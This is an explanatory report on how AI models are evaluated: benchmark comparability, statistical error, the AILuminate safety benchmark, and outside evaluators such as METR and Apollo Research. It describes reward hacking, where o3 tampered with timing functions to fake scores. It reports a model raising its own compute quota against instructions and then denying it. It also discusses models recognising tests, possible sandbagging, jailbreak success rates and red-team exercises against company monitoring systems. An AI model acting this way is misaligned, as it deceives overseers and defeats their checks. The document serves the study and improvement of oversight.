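# Regulation and Third-Party Testing as Routes to Better AI Model Evaluation

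## What an AI evaluation measures, and why two results often cannot be compared

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Most evaluations today test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some resemble school exams, with multiple-choice questions and an answer key. In others, the model spends hours trying to break into a simulated computer network. Developers run evaluations before they release a model and usually publish a selection of the results in a document called a model card or system card. Customers and officials rely heavily on these documents. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people choosing a model commonly use the developer's own figures, partly because this requires no computing power on their part.

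Those figures are hard to compare because each developer picks its own tests, runs them in its own way and decides what to publish. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, voluntary draft guidance released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The two proposed remedies are a law that requires developers to evaluate their models, and more testing and auditing by bodies outside the companies. Either would be more useful if readers could compare the results, and the obstacles to comparison arise in how an evaluator gets from a question to a score.

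### From a question to a score

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help criminals break into company networks. The evaluator first has to turn that worry into something measurable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to write down why they are testing and then define the exact ability they mean to measure. "Hacking" is too vague. A better definition would be "exploiting a common type of flaw in a small web server without human help", which also shows how much the test will leave out.

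The evaluator next chooses the tasks. For cyber skills, these are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a hidten string of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. An evaluator can write new tasks or borrow a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Borrowing takes less work and lets others check the result, but a benchmark no longer separates the leading models if they all get nearly every task right. The model may also have memorised the answers if they were on the internet when the developer gathered its training data. Some tasks are also faulty. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming problems, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of them were broken.

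The evaluator then has to get the model to show what it can do. This step, called elicitation, includes prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. A model without a way to run code will fail programming tasks that it could otherwise solve. Too much tuning inflates the score, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises may only be fitting the prompt to those particular questions. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to tune on one share of the tasks, 70 to 80% as a starting point, and to report the score from the rest, which they should not have looked at.

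Scoring is easy when the task has an answer key, or when the model writes code that passes or fails a check. A long free-text answer needs a judge, which is now often a second language model working from a marking scheme. Evaluators are supposed to compare a sample of its marks with human markers' marks.

The last step is to interpret the score. A model that solves 40 of 100 capture-the-flag tasks scores 40%. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST calls this "benchmark accuracy" and distinguishes it from "generalized accuracy", the expected score across all similar questions. The government in the example wants the second figure, or really what criminals would manage with the model against real companies, which is even further from what the benchmark measures. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because models sometimes look up the answers online or delete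 a check that they are failing, and they may behave differently when they notice signs of a test. Even when none of this happens, a low score is ambiguous, because the model may have lacked the ability or refused the task, or the machine it was running on may have crashed.

### Why the same model gets different scores

If a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, because its chance of failing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. One evaluator can therefore correctly report 10% and another 65% for the same model. Evaluators call the second kind of figure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, and published benchmarks differ in how many attempts they count. The 65% matters when an attacker can try ten times, and the 10% matters when a hospital acts on the first answer. A reader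 cannot convert one figure into the other from the headline number alone, because a 10% average over many tasks could mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, in which case ten attempts would still yield 10%.

The length of each attempt matters just as much. Language models read and write in tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word, and most tests cap how many a model may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, varied the cap in *More compute, more capability*. It expressed cyber ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The best models had a horizon of roughly two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. Progress also looked faster with the higher cap, where the trend across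 a year of new models was about 60% steeper.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account behind these figures, covering twelve models and seven benchmarks. The main experiment also varied whether a model was told if its submitted answer was right or only that the answer had been saved. Feedback helped most on a general-knowledge exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, where the model could use it to keep searching. More tokens did not help everywhere, and on a set of medical questions every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. The researchers recommend that evaluators publish a curve of score against computing effort and compare models only at matched budgets. They also note that their own results outside cybersecurity are not directly comparable with published ones, because they used at most 100 tasks from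 each benchmark.

Results also depend on the software and hardware used to run the model. An "agent" is a model that acts through software, called a scaffold, which gives it tools and feeds back the results. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the scaffold moved results on one coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, two models from 2025. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the developer Anthropic ran one model on one set of tasks under six different limits on memory and processing power. The score rose by 6 percentage points between the strictest setting and no limit at all. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, but looser limits also let the model use resource-intensive methods ruled out by the stricter ones, so the test was measuring something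 slightly different. Anthropic advises distrusting leads of less than 3 percentage points on agentic coding leaderboards until the set-ups are documented and matched.

Chance accounts for more of the difference than most leaderboards let on. Imagine that model A scores 60% and model B 66% on tests of 200 questions each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic for such cases. The standard error of a score, a measure of how far it would typically stray if one drew a fresh set of questions, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. That gives about 3.5 points for A and 3.3 for B. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the squares:

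√(3.5² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.8 points

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, so it runs from about −3 to +15 points. B may be much better than A, or slightly worse. Each test would need around 500 questions for a 6-point gap to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

An easier improvement is to give both models the same questions and analyse the difference on each one. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the noise cancels. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 4.8 to 3.4, which is still too large to settle the comparison. This method requires both models' results on each question, not just the percentage on a system card. Miller also warns that related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On one reading test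 with many questions per passage, accounting for this tripled the standard error.

Real tests are much like the invented one. Epoch AI tested a single model with different prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

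A common rulebook would solve many of these problems, but not all of them. Even when a test is standardised, so that everyone follows the same written procedure, its results are not automatically comparable, meaning that differences between them reflect differences between the models. A single fixed prompt may suit one model and confuse another. The International Network therefore says that the marking should always be the same, but that how far to fix the prompts and settings depends on the test's purpose. An evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's ability may have to set up each model in the way that suits it best. Comparability then depends on giving each model similar effort, which is much harder to write into a rule than a prompt is.

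### Who does the testing, and what they test

In first-party testing, the developer evaluates its own model. Papers disagree about the other terms. For example, an accounting firm that a developer hires to check its model against a published standard would get a different label in each of three papers. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a third-party audit as the work of an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose, which would include the firm. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would call the firm a second party, because it has a contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call it an "external" auditor and keep "third party" for those whom the developer has not hired, such as regulators and journalists.

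Assessors are most usefully classified by who controls their work. A contractor working under the developer's direction is a second party, and an assessor that is neither the developer nor such a contractor is a third party. A firm paid by the developer can still be a third party if it chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions. Whether the payment biases its judgement is an important but separate question.

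Developers and third parties seem to produce different evidence. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, on social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental harm. Developers reported little, and their reporting on bias and the environment was declining. Third parties covered bias and harmful content more broadly and more rigorously. The comparison somewhat favors third parties, because the researchers accepted company blogs and press releases but only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search. It also leaves out tests for dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons. The study's other finding is harder to dispute. Only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the model cost or how the company treated the workers who moderated its content,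 and more outside testing would not reveal those facts.

An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. It doesn't have to include testing the model. An auditor might instead interview staff, inspect security records and confirm that the company ran the evaluations it had promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits of this sort for the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. A compliance audit is narrower and checks only whether the company met a law or followed its own published rules, so a company with weak rules can pass.

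Much of what is called AI auditing does not fit the term. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published audits of whole AI systems, checking for an independent auditor and systematic use of a standard. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and there was no common procedure across them. Over 66% were concepts or proposals.

### Two routes, usually mixed

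In its pure form, regulation means that a legislature requires developers to evaluate their models and penalizes those that do not. It doesn't require an outside evaluator, so developers can write, run and grade their own tests and comply by filing a report. If the law doesn't specify a common method, ten companies can all comply and still produce ten reports that nobody can compare.

Pure third-party testing requires no law. An outside body buys access to a model like any other customer, or persuades the developer to grant more, and publishes its findings in the hope that buyers and the press notice. It can use the same method on every model it can access. But a developer can refuse to give it more than public access, or stop cooperating after a bad result.

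Few actual schemes rely purely on regulation or purely on third-party testing. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveyed US plans in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* and discussed their design in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Some plans would require independent audits of particular uses of AI. Some would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private assessors with a government's approval to certify AI systems. Others would set up one central testing body, place outside assessors within the companies, or have a government office approve models before release. The group favours outside assessment in principle, but warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

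Outside the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from, governments have written a lot about AI evaluation but required little of it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of nineteen countries and the European Union. It found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law. Of the 136, ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some documents offer a choice.

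Of those six, Schwab and colleagues count two that apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, although they write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU binds a developer in this way. Most of the provisions specify a type of test but no benchmark or pass mark, so the results would not be comparable even if everyone complied.

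The researchers made one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline can add more to the counts than a short statute; more than half of Australia's 25 provisions come from one state, New South Wales. They chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately and do not claim that the sample is representative. The survey measures what governments have written down, and more or less testing may take place than those documents describe.

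### Six questions to ask of any scheme

Readers therefore learn little about an evaluation from labels such as "audit" or "independent". They can learn more by asking six questions, which apply equally to tests of language models, cars and factory chimneys.

1. Who writes the test? A developer that chooses the questions can choose ones its model does well on.
2. Who runs it? The same questions give different scores under different budgets, scaffolds and hardware, and whoever runs the test controls all of these.
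3. Who pays? *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and urges work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the firms they inspect.
4. What access does the tester get? It can range from the public interface to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), internal documents and staff.
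5. Who sees the result? In the twenty-jurisdiction survey, fewer than a quarter of the separate provisions on assessing large-scale risks require anyone to share the findings with a named authority.
6. What follows if the developer refuses the test, or the model fails it?

Putting the answers into practice takes staff, money and time, and a scheme that looks strong on paper may lack them. An auditor of a frontier developer (a company building models near the highest capability of the day) needs people who understand evaluation, security and corporate governance, and few organisations have all of them. Testing is also expensive. AISI's cyber suite has 71 tasks, and at 50 million tokens per attempt, five attempts at each could consume almost 18 billion tokens for one model. The International Network concedes that outside evaluators will often be short of resources, and that nobody has settled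 which parts of good practice they should drop first. Evaluators also have little time between releases. The twelve models that McFadyen and colleagues studied came from just two companies, which released them within about a year.

Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined have a public body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's has the legal power to act on what it finds. Britain's AISI, one of the most active, has no statutory mandate and tests the models companies choose to submit.

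## The AILuminate benchmark: one safety test for every model

In the simplest form of third-party testing, an outside body gives every model the same test and publishes the results. AILuminate does this for chatbot safety. It measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a user who is trying to get one, then gives the chatbot one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe the method and list many of its weaknesses in *AILuminate*.

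### Who runs it and who pays

MLCommons, an American non-profit, maintains the benchmark with help from the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singaporean government agency. MLCommons grew out of a 2018 project that measured how fast computers run AI software. It has more than 125 members, and its board includes academics and people from large and small companies. Anyone can join the working group that designed AILuminate. Volunteers led the group's eight teams, the group settled design questions by consensus, and paid contractors handled the business side and the infrastructure.

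Sponsors help to fund the work. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose people have taken part, and AILuminate has graded models from all five. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons responds to concerns about conflicts of interest by citing its directors' legal duties, its open process and its use of several outside firms to write the questions. Using those firms makes it harder for an employee to favour a particular model, but developers' staff still helped to decide which hazards count and how strict the standard should be.

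### Questions, judges and grades

Version 1.0 covers twelve hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and of intellectual property. The remaining two depend on context: sexual content, and medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer. A chatbot may discuss all these subjects. For example, it can explain what nerve gas does, but it fails if it helps someone make the gas.

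Three suppliers wrote the prompts, the questions put to the chatbot. Some are written as if by a user who asks outright, and others as if by a user who knows a simple trick, such as posing as a safety researcher. The English prompts are divided into two sets of 12,000, each with 1,000 per hazard. Developers can practise on one set, a tenth of which is openly available and the rest on request. MLCommons keeps the other set hidden for official tests, and developers see only a grade report afterwards.

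Several language models judge whether each answer breaks the standard, and MLCommons combines their judgments. To train these models, two contracted companies had three people label each sample answer, with the majority deciding the label. MLCommons won't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their judgments, because a developer could otherwise filter its own model's answers with the same judges and get a perfect score even if the model were not perfectly safe.

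A system's grade depends on how its rate of harmful answers compares with a reference rate. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores. If the reference is 2%, a system earns Very Good at 1% or less, Good between 1% and 3%, Fair from 3% up to 6%, and Poor at 6% or more. Excellent instead has a fixed threshold of 0.1%, or 12 harmful answers in 12,000. Because the reference should improve over time, a Good from one version doesn't mean the same as a Good from the next, and MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid comparisons across versions or languages.

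With 12,000 prompts, chance has little effect on the overall grade. Mistakes by the judges matter more. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so they often flag safe ones, and the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the same bias affects the reference models' scores, which substantially reduces its effect on grades.

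That is only partly true, because a shared error doesn't cancel out of a ratio. Suppose the judges catch every harmful answer but also flag 1% of the safe ones. A system that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time, against 1.5% for the reference, should get Very Good because its rate is a third of the reference's. The judges would report about 1.5% and 2.5%, a ratio of 0.6, and the system would get Good. False alarms move every system's ratio to the reference closer to 1. If the judges wrongly flagged more than 0.1% of safe answers, even a system that never gave a harmful answer could not be expected to reach Excellent.

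### Which models have grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English grades for fifteen systems from seven developers, all built on 2024 models. None got Excellent. Four got Very Good, including two of Anthropic's Claude models. Eight got Good, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, two got Fair and one got Poor. Mistral Large got Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output, which is why MLCommons treats a system with changed filters, settings or standing instructions as a new system that needs its own test.

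These grades are little help in choosing among the leading models of late 2026. In May 2025, MLCommons (2025) announced grades for a newer and larger group of models without naming them in the announcement. It now counts 109 models across all its AILuminate tests. Some of the later results are anonymous, including those from a Chinese-language trial of 15 systems.

The results of a draft test of jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to drop its safeguards, are anonymous too. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade under attack than on the ordinary questions, and none scored above Good. Even these grades may be too high. In a pilot study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the firm PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. An AILuminate grade therefore describes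 how a system responds to casual misuse, and a skilled attacker would get many more harmful responses from it.

### What it achieves without a law, and what it cannot reach

AILuminate tested systems from seven developers using the same questions, judges and scale, though no law required anyone to take part. Readers can't get this comparison from the developers' own system cards. MLCommons could run the test because it only needs to send prompts and read the answers. It enforces its rules through its trademark. Companies may publish only official grades, with the version and language attached, and those that break the rules risk a public correction or a permanent ban.

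A company that would rather not have a grade has little reason to fear a ban from the benchmark. The French results cover only three systems. MLCommons lists three more, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for inclusion, but their makers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results.

AILuminate can test an unreleased model only if the developer submits it. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme that would offer testing before release and a simple risk label for buyers. Participation would still be voluntary, and the programme's backers include Google and Microsoft, whose own models could carry the label. Testing from the outside also rules out tests that require access to a model's internals or to a version without safeguards. Some companies grant such access to evaluators they invite.

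Dangerous abilities are harder to test. The weapons category measures whether a chatbot refuses to help, so one that refuses all 1,000 questions passes, no matter how much it could tell a user who got past the refusals. To measure what it could reveal, a tester needs expert questions and correct answers, and a collection of those would be dangerous in the wrong hands. AILuminate's procedures don't suit such material, because MLCommons gives out practice prompts on request and sends the hidden ones to developers' servers when it tests models there. In an interview for AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), MLCommons president Peter Mattson described the aim as product safety, which he called "near-term, practical, business value oriented".

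### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. A developer can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions, by adjusting the model until its score rises, whether or not it behaves better elsewhere. In both cases, the score is no longer a guide to how the model behaves with real users.

High scores on other safety tests show why this matters. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, collected six models' results from HELM Safety, a Stanford suite of five tests. GPT-5 averaged 0.98 out of 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.97. All six models scored at least 0.92 on four of the tests. They still differed widely on the fifth, HarmBench, where scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. High scores could mean that the models had become safer or that developers had learned what the tests reward,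 and readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of questions meant to be easy for people, gives more direct signs of memorisation. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or had accepted a false premise. The researchers kept all but 112 of the 544 questions private.

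Hiding the prompts is also AILuminate's main defence, but it weakens with use. When MLCommons tests a model through the developer's own online service, the hidden prompts pass through the developer's computers. MLCommons asks developers not to record, share or train on them, and it holds reserve prompts that it can swap in. Its contracts also bar suppliers from selling the same prompts elsewhere. However, according to the checklist that Ghosh and colleagues published, MLCommons had not searched the web for copies of its prompts or planted a "canary", a distinctive string that can later reveal whether a model trained on the file. That checklist later grew into a general catalogue of the ways benchmarks give misleading results, which *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applied to AILuminate.

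MLCommons offers the practice test for "iterative in-house alignment" but tells developers not to train on the prompts. A much better result on the practice set than on the hidden one would suggest that a model had memorised the practice questions. The comparison wouldn't reveal whether a model had been tuned to the general style of the prompts, because both sets are random draws from the same pool. The rules also forbid some shortcuts, such as teaching a model to refuse whole topics because they are on the hazard list.

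MLCommons also says developers have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. This is hard to reconcile with its hope that buyers will use the grades, and a risk label would strengthen the incentive. An incentive doesn't prove that any developer has trained on the hidden prompts, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to find out.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Even with secret questions, a model's score depends on how many of its tries must be right. The exam by Kelly and colleagues has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and they asked each of 18 models every question six times. From those answers they estimated how often a model would get a single try right, how often it would get at least one of 16 tries right (four at each question in a group), and how often it would get all 16 right.

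| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. The models rank in nearly the same order in the last two columns, but the gaps between them change. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 when all 16 must be right. If every try were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The top models do better than that because their failures cluster on a few questions.

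Scores also depend on how a test treats refusals. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score by more than 4 points under the strict rule, while AILuminate counts a refusal as a safe answer. MLCommons concedes that a useless system could pass its test by refusing everything, but considers this unlikely in practice.

Google's researchers wrote the exam and a Google model marked the answers, which could favor Google's models, although a check with an Anthropic model disagreed with only about 3% of the answers marked wrong. The choice of questions may matter more. At least one of five models had to fail each original question, and two of those models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and only one was OpenAI's. This could have made the exam harder for Google's and Anthropic's later models than for OpenAI's, which took three of the top four places.

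AILuminate bases its grades on the percentage of harmful answers, which is closer to the single-try column. But a user who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If a system gave a harmful answer on 1% of independent tries, 16 tries would produce at least one about 15% of the time.

### Staff, money and time

Once built, the test takes little compute to run. If answers averaged 500 tokens, an official AILuminate test would generate about 6 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what AISI's cyber suite can use on one model.

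Building and maintaining the benchmark takes far more resources. Over 100 researchers and engineers worked on version 1.0, many of them volunteers, alongside the three prompt suppliers and two labelling companies. Ghosh and colleagues don't give a total cost, and MLCommons is still asking for money and volunteers. The French version was not ready for the original launch, and MLCommons lists Hindi as still in development.

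Kelly and colleagues show more clearly how much labour is involved. They began with 1,575 questions and kept about a third. People answered the 315 original questions 1,260 times in all, to show which were really easy. Of the 251 groups that passed, the researchers then threw out 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults. They started writing in May 2026, finished in late July and published in November. Of the 18 models in their main results, 16 came out after the last question was written.

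## Outside evaluators invited in by AI companies

Some developers invite outside organisations to test a model before release, or to examine how the company trains and monitors its models. Invited evaluators can see far more than MLCommons can, but only on terms the developer accepts.

### Fifteen days with o3

Before OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it gave earlier versions of both models to METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. METR's work lasted 15 days, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. METR also received some of OpenAI's own test results and help interpreting its findings. It has been careful not to call itself an auditor, and explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight".

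METR measured the time horizons of o3 and o4-mini, meaning the length of task each model could complete on its own with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, and METR judged both more capable than other public models. AISI uses an 80% success rate, so its time horizons aren't directly comparable with METR's.

METR also found that in about 1% of all attempts, o3 tried to get a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. One task was to make a program for graphics chips run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the functions that timed the program so that they recorded a tiny running time. With so few runs, the true rate on this task could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 40%.

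METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how researchers looked for cheating by first reading runs with suspiciously high scores. In the three groups of tasks where this exposed cheating, they read every run and found many more attempts, a lot of which had failed and so had not raised the score. On another set of tasks, no score could exceed 1, so cheating didn't stand out, and the researchers used a second language model to flag suspicious runs. Both methods produced many false alarms. METR counted successful cheating as a score of zero, which made its estimate of o3's capabilities lower than automatic scoring alone would have.

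In remarks quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had tested o3 for a relatively short time with simple scaffolds, and expected that more elicitation could raise the scores. It saw no sign of sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability) in o3's outputs, but warned that outputs might not reveal it. Detecting it reliably would probably require examining the model's internal reasoning. METR also thought that testing a model after training could support only limited assurances about its safety.

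Even comparing o3 with METR's own earlier results took extra work, because METR had updated its tasks. It retested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new tasks, where it scored 54 minutes, and ran o3 on the old ones to extend its trend line. In the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a reader pointed out that o3 seemed to have a cap of 16 million tokens per task and Claude only 2 million. A METR employee replied that more tokens would probably not have helped much, but that this view might be out of date. AISI's later results with higher caps suggest that the reader was right to raise the difference.

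Two other outside evaluators tested the same models. Pattern Labs, a security firm since renamed Irregular, gave o3 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 59% of the challenges it rated as professional level, but it used different challenges and its own difficulty ratings, and it gave the model 12 attempts at each, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported incidents as well as scores. In one, o3 or o4-mini was told not to change its quota of 100 computing credits, but raised it to 500 and later denied having done so. Such incidents are useful to know about, but they can't be compared directly with a percentage from Pattern Labs or a time horizon from METR.

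### What developers let evaluators see

Readers can judge a result better if they know what access the evaluator had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found no common way of describing this access and proposed three levels of it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer reveals about it | When it might be enough |
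|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning ("black-box") | Minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some of the internals, such as the probability of each possible next token ("grey-box") | Substantial information | A release with a large jump in ability |
| AL3 | See all the internals and retrain the model ("white-box") | Comprehensive information | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

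The information might cover training data, safeguards and the developer's own test results. Charnock and colleagues also classify evaluations by how much time evaluators get before release, from none to more than 20 working days. They note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR's work on o3 would fall near AL1, with more than the minimum information.

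Deeper access makes some tests far more sensitive. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 tries. An evaluator who samples 100 answers has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999^100). With access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator can estimate the chance of that answer without having to sample it. Retraining lets an evaluator remove the model's refusals and see how it answers without them. A developer can also supply a version trained not to refuse, in which case the evaluator needs only black-box access.

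Giving evaluators more access also means that more information could leak. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could use the probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. They suggest safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire and rooms where visitors read documents on site. RUSI, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts for *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) and drew up a matrix that matches types of access with their risks. Attackers have already targeted evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

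Charnock and colleagues intended the levels partly to clarify a European code of practice that calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The levels could also help readers interpret conflicting results. If an evaluator with AL1 access finds no dangerous ability and one with AL3 access finds it, the AL3 result should get more weight. But the levels don't cover tasks, token caps or scoring, so scores from two evaluators with the same access aren't necessarily comparable.

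### From testing a model to watching a company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. First, a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company. Second, the risk also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research argues that the problem behind an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arose too early in development for a test of the final version to have caught it.

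METR's work in 2026 reflects the same concern. It still tested models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But in March one of its staff also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research group. Both exercises found new weaknesses. They are more alike than most outside evaluations of two companies, but they don't show which company's monitoring is better. The teams differed in size, the Anthropic exercise covered only part of the company's systems, and the number of weaknesses found depends on how hard the testers looked and where.

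METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as very low. METR, which saw additional non-public material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review is closer to an audit than to a test, because METR checked an argument against evidence.

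SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, wrote 350 unpublished virology questions and supplied them to OpenAI, which itself used them to test o3.

### The offer to embed evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow the growth in their models' abilities. He proposed placing evaluators inside the companies so that outsiders could confirm that a slowdown was real. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported the terms for Anthropic. Evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable.

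Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei was being "extremely naive". He was concerned about what the evaluators would be given, arguing that auditors mainly need access to people and that one with a million documents can do no more than one with none. He also expected evaluators with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks to befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

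Both also objected to the redactions. Chiodo thought a company that reserved the right to hold things back had "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected political and commercial interests to decide what Anthropic removed, despite Amodei's promise. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) raised "inconvenient questions" about whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

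Anthropic has since answered some of these objections. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun work with access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It defended redaction on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its plan for embedded evaluators includes direct conversations with employees, which would meet Chiodo's first objection if carried out.

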